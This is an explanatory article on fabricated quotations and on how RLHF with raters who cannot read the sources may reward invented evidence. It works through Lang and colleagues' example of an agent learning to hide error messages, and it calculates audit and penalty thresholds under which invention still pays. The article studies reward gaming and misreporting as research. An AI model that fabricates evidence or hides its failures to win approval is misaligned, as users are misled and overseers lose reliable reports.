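# Fabricated quotes and unverifiable claims when human raters cannot read long source documents

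## Judging an answer about a document one has not read

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to report what is in a contract, a novel, or a pile of research papers. Developers train and test many of these models using the judgments of raters, who score an answer or pick the better of two. Often the rater has not read the source document, so an invented quotation looks exactly like a real one and can earn the same approval.

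Book editors have the same problem. In May 2026 the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is true. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, which he disclosed in the acknowledgments. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reported that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that he later found 26 faulty quotations in it. *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the New York Times article that exposed the problem, reports more than half a dozen, but only in the sections the newspaper reviewed. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, reports about 20 AI-fabricated quotations and says about 30 people worked on the book without stopping them. The counts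 may differ partly because a real sentence credited to the wrong book is faulty but not fabricated.

Rosenbaum's description of which errors got through is more useful than the count. Early on, the AI tools gave him links that led nowhere, false DOI numbers (the permanent identifiers of academic papers) and quotations with no source, all of which were easy to catch. Some errors that looked plausible survived, including two quotations credited to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who told the Times that the words do not appear in it. Anyone who had searched the book for those words would have found the error. Rosenbaum says editors did challenge citations, but evidently nobody checked every quotation against its source.

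The case shows readers approving text without opening its sources. It is not evidence about training, because nobody compared a model's quotations before and after a training step, and one author's trouble with a finished chatbot does not show what training added to what the model would have produced anyway.

### What the rater sees, and where the rating goes

Three kinds of task put raters in the editors' position. In summarisation, the rater sees the source beside one summary or two competing ones. That works well enough when the source is a Reddit post, as it was in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), but the rater can't read the whole source when it is a book or a court record. In question answering about a long document, the rater gets the question, the model's answer, usually an argument with quotations, and the document itself, often under a time limit. Research across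 documents is the hardest of the three to check, because the rater sees a finished report with citations and has to open a separate link for each source. Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations, which gives some idea of the work involved.

Ratings can be used to test a model or to train it. The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the 2020 summarising study is a clear example of its three steps.

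1. Raters compare pairs of summaries of the same post and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on those choices. This is a second model that takes a post and a summary and returns a number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two scores predicts the log odds of the raters' choice:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{P(B \text{ preferred to } A)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

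3. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes new summaries. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored high.

If summary A scores two points above summary B, the reward model predicts that raters would choose A about 88 times in 100. The score r is based only on what raters tend to like, including things they like by mistake.

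Current practice is more varied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also covers rejection sampling, where the reward model only filters candidate answers, and direct alignment algorithms, which adjust the policy using pairs of preferences without a reward model. All of these methods rely on people's preferences, so removing the reward model does not remove the rater's mistakes.

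*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. True correctness, R\*, is what the developers want. Establishing it typically requires experts working without a time limit, often several per question, which is too expensive at scale. Human approval, R^human, is an individual rater's judgment under a time limit. The training reward, R^train, is an automatic substitute for that judgment, such as a reward model's score. A wrong answer can receive both the rater's approval and a high training reward.

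Human approval can rise without any gain in correctness. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters accept 50 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Human approval is then 70%, correctness is 60%, and the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, is 50%. If the policy changes so that raters accept 30 of the 40 wrong answers, approval rises to 80% and the false positive rate to 75%. The policy still gets 60 questions right, but a developer who tracked only approval would report progress.

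R\* also fails to detect fabricated evidence, at least as Wen and colleagues compute it for question answering. The policy has to pick an option and argue for it, but R\* depends only on whether the option is correct. A correct answer supported by an invented quotation therefore still gets an R\* of 1.

### The reading time a rater does not have

The questions in that study come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it because existing tests used passages a person could finish in a few minutes. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts, which average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are mostly articles from the magazine Slate, with a small set of other non-fiction. Writers read the whole text before composing a question with four answer options.

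Two groups of annotators then tested each question. One group read the whole text without a time limit, and their majority vote determined the correct answer. The other group saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or keyword-search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong make up the HARD subset, which is almost exactly half of the dataset. People with enough time to read could still answer most of these questions. A fresh set of unhurried readers, three per question, scored 89.1% on the HARD questions by majority vote and 93.5% overall.

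A 5,000-token text takes roughly 16 minutes to read at an assumed 240 words a minute. It has about 3,750 words, based on Pang and colleagues' conversion of 2,000–8,000 tokens to 1,500–6,000 words, or three words to every four tokens. The assumed speed is fair, since *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so the same text would take them about 12 to 21 minutes.

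Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes. A rater reading 240 words a minute would get through 720 words in that time, under a fifth of the text, with no time left for the question, the answer or the argument. Finishing the text would require reading 1,250 words a minute. According to a review of speed reading cited by Brysbaert, people cannot read faster than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding.

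Even Pang and colleagues' unhurried annotators averaged only two and a half to three minutes per question, based on an estimated 50–60 minutes for a text and all 20 of its questions. But they read the text once for all 20 questions, while a rater who gets a single question about an unfamiliar text has to fit the reading into the same three minutes.

Not every question requires the whole text. Even for the HARD subset, annotators said that a question needed a third of the text or more only 26.1% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, similarly reports that extracting the right paragraphs is enough for most of them. (Some questions had annotation errors and had to be corrected or deleted.) The rater's difficulty is therefore mostly in finding the right paragraph and knowing that it is the right one. When a model's answer includes a quotation, the model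 appears to have already found that paragraph.

### Kinds of bad evidence

Not every bad piece of evidence is an invention, and the varieties call for different checks. Take an invented memo by a harbour manager named Okoro:

> The ferry carried 4,100 passengers in March, the most in any month since 2019. Most of them travelled in the first week, when tickets were free. Ticket income for the month did not cover fuel. Captain Reyes told the council, "I would not run this boat in winter." The council votes in June.

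Someone asks a model whether the ferry paid its way in March. Each line below could turn up in the answer.

| Kind of failure | Example | Result of a text search in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | Okoro writes that "the service has already paid for itself." | No match |
| Altered quotation | Okoro writes that "ticket income for the month did cover fuel." | No match for the full wording |
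| Cherry-picked quotation | The ferry is paying its way: March traffic was "the most in any month since 2019." | Match |
| Real quotation, wrong place | Okoro warns, "I would not run this boat in winter." | Match, but the speaker is Reyes |
| Unsupported paraphrase | Okoro expects passenger numbers to keep rising. | No quoted words to search for |
| Claim about the whole document | Okoro never mentions free travel. | Depends on the search term |

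Text search is good at exposing fabricated and altered quotations if the searcher pastes in the entire quotation. Searching for only the first few words is risky. "Ticket income for the month did" occurs in the memo, and a hurried rater who sees the highlighted match may not read on to the "not". In a real example from Rosenbaum's book, a quotation attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre opens with a phrase he did use, "a form of ideological supremacy", and continues with words that he told the Times he had not said verbatim. A search for the opening phrase would have found a match. McIntyre added that the ideas were in keeping with his work, whereas Barrett said that the quotations under her name were wrong as well as absent from her book. Text search cannot show whether a fabricated quotation fits its supposed author's views, because it finds no match either way.

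Searching for a misattributed quote can mislead because the result depends on where one looks. The captain's warning is in the memo, so a search finds it, and only someone who reads the surrounding words will notice that Okoro is not the speaker. In his book, Rosenbaum credited a quotation to Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had said it in a 2023 radio interview. A search of her book would find nothing, as it would for a fabricated quote, and only a wider search would show that the words were hers.

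Searching for a quotation doesn't detect cherry-picking, because the words are real and in the right place. The problem is that the passage does not give sufficient grounds for the claim. In a five-sentence memo, everyone sees the free tickets and the fuel bill. If the same facts are spread over 3,750 words, a rater who looks up the quotation finds it, feels reassured, and has no particular reason to keep reading, which is arguably worse than not checking at all. An unsupported paraphrase has the same problem but gives the rater no quotation to search for, so the rater must first work out which passage it could rest on.

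Claims about a whole document, such as "Okoro never mentions free travel", are easier to refute than to confirm. A single counterexample refutes this one, and a search for "free" finds it at once. But a search for "free travel" finds nothing, so the false claim looks true. When such a claim is true, no keyword search can confirm it, because the search can't rule out a mention in other words. Somebody has to read the document to the end. This takes ten seconds for the ferry memo, but for a rater with three minutes and a long text, the claim is unverifiable, meaning that this rater cannot settle it with the material and time given, even if another person could.

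All six labels describe outputs. A quotation is fabricated if its words do not occur in the source, which a rater can check by comparing the two texts. The comparison does not show how the model came to produce those words. A language model generates text one token at a time, and nothing in that process forces the words between quotation marks to match a source, so it can produce a fluent false quotation without any aim. Intent to deceive is a much stronger claim, because it would require something like the model registering that the quotation is false and producing it because the reader will believe it.

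The terms used in the research can make it unclear whether a model means to deceive. Wen and colleagues write of models that "mislead" raters, and they call the behaviour U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, where researchers cause the bad behaviour on purpose, for example by prompting a model to deceive people or by fine-tuning it to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appears. Both terms describe what the people training the model intended, and a model could show either behaviour with or without anything that could be called a motive.

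## Why inventing evidence can raise a model's reward

RLHF reinforces whatever raters approve, so a policy can learn to invent quotations without any motive to do so. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF mathematically for raters who see only part of what happened. Earlier theory had assumed that raters see all of it.

### The rater's guess about the unseen part

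In this model, a policy acts step by step and produces a history, s. The history has a true value, G(s), which is how good the rater would judge it to be with full information. The rater sees only an observation, o, such as a log file, and several histories can leave the same log, so the rater has to guess. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief, B(s′ | o), which gives each possible history a probability. The rater's estimate is the average value over those possibilities:

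$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Suppose a log is consistent with two histories, one worth 1 point and the other worth −5, and the rater thinks they are equally likely. The rater will estimate −2 points whichever one happened.

When the rater compares two logs, the difference between the two estimates determines the odds of preferring one log to the other, just as the difference between two scores does in a reward model. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs, whereas the developer wanted the highest average G, written J. The result extends to direct preference optimisation, one of the direct alignment algorithms.

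The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy, here the best policy by the true measure J.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. Raters score it higher, and they also overrate it more.
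- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference policy's. Raters underrate it less, but the work it does is worse.

Overjustification is less harmless than it sounds. For example, a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time discussing what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but the meeting is less useful to the student.

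The main theorem is that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures. (The theorem assumes that a given history always produces the same log.) The proof is short. For any history, the estimate minus the true value equals E⁺ − E⁻, so on average

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

If a policy does at least as well as the best policy on J_obs but worse on J, its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. Despite the word "deceptive", neither definition involves intent.

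### A hidden error message, step by step

In the paper's worked example, an AI agent setting up a computer earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the rater dislikes the hiding itself.

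If the log shows that the drivers installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error. The rater assigns probability p_H to the second possibility. In one setting that Lang and colleagues tested, CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and p_H is 0.5.

1. A normal installation ends at 11 points or at −4, for an average of 3.5. The log shows which, so the rater's estimate is also 3.5.
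2. An installation with errors discarded ends at 11 or at −5, for an average of 3. It is the worse choice.
3. The rater can't tell the hidden failure from stopping early, and so values that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. The estimate for this policy averages 11 and −2, which is 4.5.
4. RLHF favours 4.5 over 3.5, and the agent learns to discard its errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5 points.

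Hiding a failure earns the agent more reward than showing it whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r), which is 0.83 here. Even a rater who is 80% sure that a failure has been left out of the log therefore teaches the agent to hide failures, because the rater scores a visible failure slightly lower than a probable one.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. In a second setting, CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. The rater is 90% sure that silence means the agent is hiding a failure.

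| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, first setting | Rater's estimate, first setting | True value, second setting | Rater's estimate, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA with errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The second setting leads to overjustification. The rater marks down the agent that sensibly stopped, since its log looks as if it hid something. RLHF selects the visible installation, which will probably fail, because the error message proves that the agent hid nothing. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated rater, the agent learned the predicted behaviour in both settings. These simulations had only a handful of states and no language model, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how often the problem occurs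 in practice.

### From log files to long documents

Lang and colleagues do not discuss quotations, so applying their theory to documents is an extension. In this extension, the source document corresponds to the unseen history, the observation is the answer plus whatever the rater manages to look up, and the belief is the rater's guess about how often quotations like these are genuine.

Without the source, the rater's score for any quotation reflects how trustworthy such quotations usually are, so a convincing fake gets credit that the genuine ones earned. If it also raises the policy's reward, the result is deceptive inflation. Overjustification would look like an answer with nine quotations where one would have settled the question. All nine could be real, and a distrustful rater may well be reassured by them, but the reader has more to get through for no better answer. (If the extra quotations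 help the reader enough to be worth the time, the policy is not doing anything wrong.)

The paper's model does not fit answers about documents perfectly. In the model, the log comes from the computer, and Lang and colleagues explicitly set aside AI systems that report their own results. An answer about a document is such a report. The mathematics still works if we count the answer as part of the history, but a policy that writes its own evidence has far more ways to look good than an agent that can only delete error messages.

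Another example in the paper shows that raters cannot solve the problem by scoring answers more cleverly. Adapted to documents, the example has three policies. One always answers "the document does not settle this". Another always produces convincing quotations, inventing them if necessary. The third, which developers want, reads carefully, usually finds real evidence, and says so when there is none. If raters prefer answers with quotations, the inventing policy scores highest because it always supplies them. If raters instead prefer answers that admit a lack of evidence, the policy that always gives that answer scores highest. The careful policy cannot score highest as long as its quotations look the same as invented ones, so what raters see has to change.

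### How many quotations a rater has to check

The obvious change is to have raters check a few quotations. In an example with made-up numbers, a model answers a question that the document does not settle, and 3 of the answer's 12 quotations are invented. The reward is the probability that raters approve the answer, which is 0.8 if they find no invented quotation and 0.1 if they find one. An honest "the document does not settle this" has a 0.5 probability of approval.

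If the rater checks one of the 12 quotations at random, the chance of picking one of the 3 fakes is 25%. The expected reward for inventing quotations is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, which is higher than the 0.5 for not inventing any. If the rater checks two, the chance of catching at least one fake rises to 45%, and the expected reward falls to 0.48, slightly below 0.5.

In general, let an answer have N quotations, m of them invented, and let the rater check k at random. The chance d of catching a fake is

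$$d = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Write a for the approval rate when no fake turns up, b for the rate when one does, and h for the approval rate of the honest answer. Invention pays as long as (1 − d)a + db is greater than h, which rearranges to

$$d < \frac{a-h}{a-b}$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Changing one number at a time shows what matters.

| Change to the example | Catch rate needed to deter invention | Random checks needed |
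|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 2 |
| Only 1 of the 12 quotations is invented | 43% | 6 |
| Raters approve the honest answer 30% of the time | 71% | 4 |
| Raters approve the honest answer 65% of the time | 21% | 1 |
| A caught fake earns −0.5 instead of 0.1 | 23% | 1 |

The second row is worrying because two checks deter a policy from inventing three quotations but not from inventing one, and one is enough if the whole argument rests on it. If raters are also careless and miss one in five of the fakes they look up, perhaps because they search for only the first few words, two checks catch a fake only 37% of the time, and inventing evidence again raises the expected reward.

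This reasoning assumes that raters pick which quotations to check at random. A rater who checks only the first one will never catch a policy that puts its fabricated quotations later.

### What has to be true for invention to pay

The first requirement is that the rater has a wrong belief about how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. A rater who knew that a quarter of a policy's quotations were fake would discount them by the right amount, and a policy that invented more would get lower scores on average. Lang and colleagues rightly call this assumption unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, so an accurate belief soon goes out of date. Even a perfectly informed rater would have to give identical-looking answers the same score, so the guarantee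 covers the policy's average and not each answer.

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a policy already does some of the time, so the policy also has to invent quotations occasionally before training can reinforce the habit. The theory describes the best possible policy after unlimited comparisons, which real training never reaches. Language models probably meet this condition easily, since they invent quotations without any encouragement. But an invented quotation is of little use if it clashes with what the rater can see, such as the rest of the answer. Halstead and Westover make the same point about a reward model that cannot see a model's reasoning. All else being equal, it would give its highest rating to an output that falsely claims to have followed the user's instructions about how to reason, but the false claim helps only if the visible answer looks like what that reasoning would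 have produced.

In theory, penalties can remove the incentive even when checks are rare. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the general condition. If a false report gains V when it succeeds and loses L when an audit exposes it, and both kinds of report take the same effort to produce, lying no longer raises the expected reward once d(V + L) is at least V. This is the quotation formula with V = a − h and L = h − b. Doubling the penalty should therefore allow considerably less auditing.

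In one training experiment, rare audits with heavy fines worked less well than frequent audits with mild ones. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies of one to two billion parameters against a weak reward model. In random audits, they replaced its score with that of two stronger reward models and fined the policy for excess reward. They kept the audit rate times the fine multiplier constant, so under simple deterrence theory the results should have been equal. With mild fines and audits of 20% of answers, language models acting as judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and fines ten times as heavy, they did so 67.2% of the time, barely above the 66.6% with no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a few enormous fines dominating the training updates.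 The audits measured overall quality rather than quotations, but it seems likely that a rare, huge penalty for a fabricated quote would cause the same problem.

A model can evade a predictable audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a rule that directs audits towards the factors a model reports as important to its decision. Under this rule, a model that reports no important factors escapes the audit, unless some audits take place regardless of the report. Similarly, if raters check only direct quotes, a policy could switch to paraphrase.

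Approving honest non-answers more often takes the least work of the changes in the table above, because it requires no checking. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in training on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics. A moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Too much reward would teach a model to give up on questions it could have answered.

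### Incentive or inability

A simpler explanation for invented evidence is that the model doesn't have the information and guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that much of this starts in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text and no rater is involved. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling valid from invalid statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

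Unlike a stranger's birthday, the text of a source document is often in the prompt, but the model may still fail to use it correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the word has one D. A model that makes this mistake could easily garble a sentence from page 80 of a contract.

Kalai and colleagues use incentives to explain why guessing survives later training. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In the quotation formula, b and h are then both zero, so the threshold becomes 100% and guessing raises the expected reward unless exposure is certain. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring, though, not raters who skip the reading. They also cite evidence that RLHF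 reduces some false statements, such as common misconceptions, which makes it harder to blame RLHF for invention in general.

If inability alone explained the inventions, changing the reward should make little difference, because the model would know no more than before. Wang and colleagues ran a test close to this. They asked two policies about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist, so neither policy could have known anything about them. Before reinforcement learning, the policies invented details in 83% and 95% of their answers. Neither of the two reward models used in training could check facts. Training against the one that gave higher scores to confident specifics raised the rates to 97% and 100%. With the other, which gave higher scores to displays of diligence such as explaining how to look something up, the rates fell to 17% and 30%.

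So the reward made a very large difference, but most of the invention was already present before the reward was applied. The policies trained for diligence had low rates, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The experiment had no source documents and no human raters, and larger models may behave differently.

Inability and incentive can also work together, which seems the most plausible explanation for invented quotations. A model fails to find a passage, and training determines whether it admits this or invents one. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes this situation with an economic model in which an evaluator chooses between a system that has the facts and one that doesn't. The uninformed system invents answers in order to be chosen. In the basic version, its invented answers have exactly the same overall distribution as the true ones,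 so a rater would have no telltale style to look for.

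## What raters approve when they do not open the source

If raters cannot tell real evidence from invented evidence without opening the source, a worthless citation should help an answer about as much as a good one. Two large collections of votes published in 2025 allow a check of this prediction, but their results conflict.

### The public's votes on answers with links

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes on chatbots that search the web before answering. Over seven weeks from March 2025, about 11,650 people in 136 countries asked their own questions. Each saw two answers side by side from unnamed models, with clickable links in the text. They could vote at any point for either answer, for a tie, or against both, without logging in or opening a link. The study collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

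The user who asked each question also voted on the answers. Users know best what they wanted to find out, but they usually ask because they don't know the answer. Miroyan and colleagues therefore treat a vote as a preference and don't claim that the winning answer was correct. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

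Miroyan and colleagues checked the quality of the citations in about 780 conversations by downloading more than 20,000 of the cited web pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into pairs of one claim and one link, then read each page and labelled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

The last step was a regression, which asks how the odds of winning change with the number of pairs of each kind:

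$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

Here θ is each model's general strength, x_k is how far answer A is ahead of answer B on feature k (on a normalised scale), and β_k is how strongly that lead affects which answer wins. β_k was 0.29 for supporting pairs and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between otherwise equal answers, a one-unit lead in either would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting pairs had no significant effect.

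The two matching coefficients seem to support the prediction, but less strongly than they first appear to, because both may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. Every pair contains a claim as well as a link, so an answer with more pairs usually says more. Voters liked long answers (the coefficient for length was 0.334), and the description of this regression mentions no control for length. Even so, if voters had noticed irrelevant links and minded them, the second coefficient should have been well below the first.

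Voters would have had trouble noticing that a pair was irrelevant. In the irrelevant pairs, Miroyan and colleagues found pages that were only loosely related to the claim and claims that differed subtly from the page. A reader has to open the page to see either problem, and nobody reports how many voters did. The result for contradicting pairs is harder to interpret, because an effect can fail to reach significance just because there are few cases.

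Answers with more total citations were also more likely to win (coefficient 0.209). The effect was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. This may be because people can test debugging advice but have little to judge an analysis by except how well sourced it looks.

An experiment that showed the same answers to some voters with links and to others without would settle whether links sway votes. Miroyan and colleagues came close when they entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it in a general chatbot arena, and hid the links so that they would not affect the vote. The version with search won 143 times and lost 156 times, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where links were visible, the model without search lost to models with search by 126 to 90, with 99 ties. The links may not explain the difference,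 because the questions and the opponents changed too, and people on a search site probably ask more questions that need a search.

### Researchers' votes on answers with citations

Researchers seem to be harder to impress. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of contest for questions about scientific literature. The voters in the first phase were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. For every question, the system searched a large collection of papers and gave the 30 best passages and abstracts to two randomly chosen models. Each model wrote an answer with citations, and the researcher picked the better one. Zhao and colleagues removed bold type and bullet points, which are known to sway voters, and collected more than 20,000 votes.

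A different language model, o4-mini, labelled the citations, and the regression had the same form. Each percentage below is the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit ahead on the feature and otherwise equal. The percentages rest on the assumption that both studies scaled the features the same way, which Zhao and colleagues also assume when they compare their coefficients with the earlier ones.

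| Feature | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | See the row above |
| Length of the answer | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

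So among researchers, a bad citation hurt an answer about as much as a good one helped it, and the number of citations hardly mattered. The obvious explanation is expertise, since someone who works in a field may recognise a paper from its authors and year and know without opening it that it is about something else.

At least three other explanations are consistent with the data. First, Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. If researchers voted against answers with contradicting citations but ignored irrelevant ones, the combined coefficient could still be negative. Second, the models were drawing on the same 30 search results, so their worst citations were probably still papers on the topic, whereas a chatbot with access to the whole web can cite almost anything. Third, a model that has misunderstood the question is likely to write a muddled answer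 and also to cite badly. A researcher who votes against the answer because it is muddled will appear in the regression to be voting against its citations.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 100 comparisons in which a researcher had rejected both answers or voted against one of the three top-ranked models. Misreading the cited papers was one of the five most common types of failure. This is some evidence that misreadings lose votes, but the analysts identified the misreadings, and the voters may have objected to something else.

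### Fewer citations, or fewer repeats

A later study, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict both results. It reports that people prefer answers with fewer but more diverse citations. Its main dataset is 12,249 SciArena votes, so it reanalyzes votes by the same group of researchers and is not an independent replication. An answer won 1.8 percentage points more often when it was one standard deviation ahead in citation diversity, and 3.5 points less often when it was one standard deviation ahead in number of citations. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the number of citations had a small positive effect.

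The likely reason for the change of sign is what each regression holds constant. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i:

$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An answer that cites eight papers equally often has a diversity of 3 bits, whether it cites each paper once or twice. If five of an answer's eight citations go to one paper and the other three go to different papers, the diversity drops to about 1.5 bits. With diversity in the regression, the coefficient for the number of citations therefore mostly measures the effect of citing the same papers again. Researchers seem to dislike that, which is a much narrower finding than a dislike of citations. Hou and colleagues also control for how much content is unique to each answer, which removes some of the credit that a well-cited answer gets for saying more.

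The second dataset, ResearchQA, is small, with 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, all between the same two models. Diversity again helped (by 11.7 points) and more citations again hurt (by 6.5 points, with a confidence interval that narrowly excludes zero). These answers used numbered citations with a reference list at the end, but sometimes a number in the text had no entry in the list, or an entry was never cited in the text. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than its rival won 10.1 points less often.

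Of the citation errors in these studies, this is the only one a rater can find without opening a source, and it has the clearest penalty. A rater who opened nothing would miss an invented paper with a tidy entry in the reference list. Hou and colleagues report that raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources, but neither dataset shows who looked at them. All of these regressions report correlations, so they can show which answers won but not whether the citations were the reason.

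Developers often replace raters with LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare answers. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four such judges, which saw the answers but not the sources. None significantly penalised mismatches. Hou and colleagues then tampered with the reference lists in ResearchQA. Shuffling the words of each title, or giving papers the wrong year of publication, made judges choose the answer 5.9 to 20.1 points less often. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles linked to the wrong papers, reduced this rate by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for two of the four judges. A reward based on such judges would discourage odd-looking references but do little to discourage normal-looking ones that link to the wrong paper.

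### True statements that raters cannot find

Most summaries contain no quotations or links to show a rater where to look, so a rater may fail to find the evidence for a true statement and wrongly reject it as false. The votes above concern only the opposite mistake, approving a false statement.

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested short promotional summaries of hotels for the travel company trivago. They recruited 124 people online to mark errors in 496 summaries, with the hotel's description shown alongside. Each person got ten summaries, two of which were attention checks with errors planted to be obvious. One described a Dubai hotel as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed, even though the researchers had run three pilot studies, screened the participants and offered a bonus for passing.

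More often, however, workers marked too much. Company experts reviewed 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found nothing wrong with 32 of them. Two groups of workers who read the same summaries also disagreed about where the errors were. Only about 28% to 38% of the passages marked by one group overlapped with a passage marked by the other.

The false alarms were more frequent when the hotel description was longer. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as an error when they could not quickly find it in the description. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the instructions, which explicitly encouraged workers to search with Ctrl+F, a method that works poorly on paraphrases. For example, one correct summary said that guests could shop at the Mall of the Emirates "thanks to the hotel's convenient location". The description says the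 hotel is a five-minute walk from the mall, which a worker would find by searching for "mall" but probably not by searching for "convenient".

Wrong rejections would distort training differently from wrong approvals. Penalizing true statements that the rater can't find would encourage a policy to leave them out and stick to what is easy to locate, such as the opening paragraphs. That would make its summaries of long contracts less useful, since people ask for them partly to learn about the clause on page 80. It would also further encourage the policy to pad its answers with quotations, which are the easiest thing to search for.

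Finding the relevant passage is hard for specialists too. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two graduate students in language technology checked 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. Ding, Luo and colleagues observed that locating the evidence took the most time, though they give no timings. They added a tool that highlights likely passages whenever the annotator selects a sentence.

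Ding and colleagues also show that some apparent mistakes are disagreements about the rules. A news story in their dataset says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A careful rater who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket will approve the summary's sentence, but an equally careful rater who doesn't know this may reject it because the story never mentions six Masters wins. Ding and colleagues therefore created a separate label for statements that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. On average it applied to about 9% of sentences, more than the roughly 6% that GPT-5, a leading model at the time, got wrong. Unless the instructions say how much outside knowledge is allowed, a study could count many of these sentences as rater errors, whether raters approved or rejected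 them.

### One false sentence in a good summary

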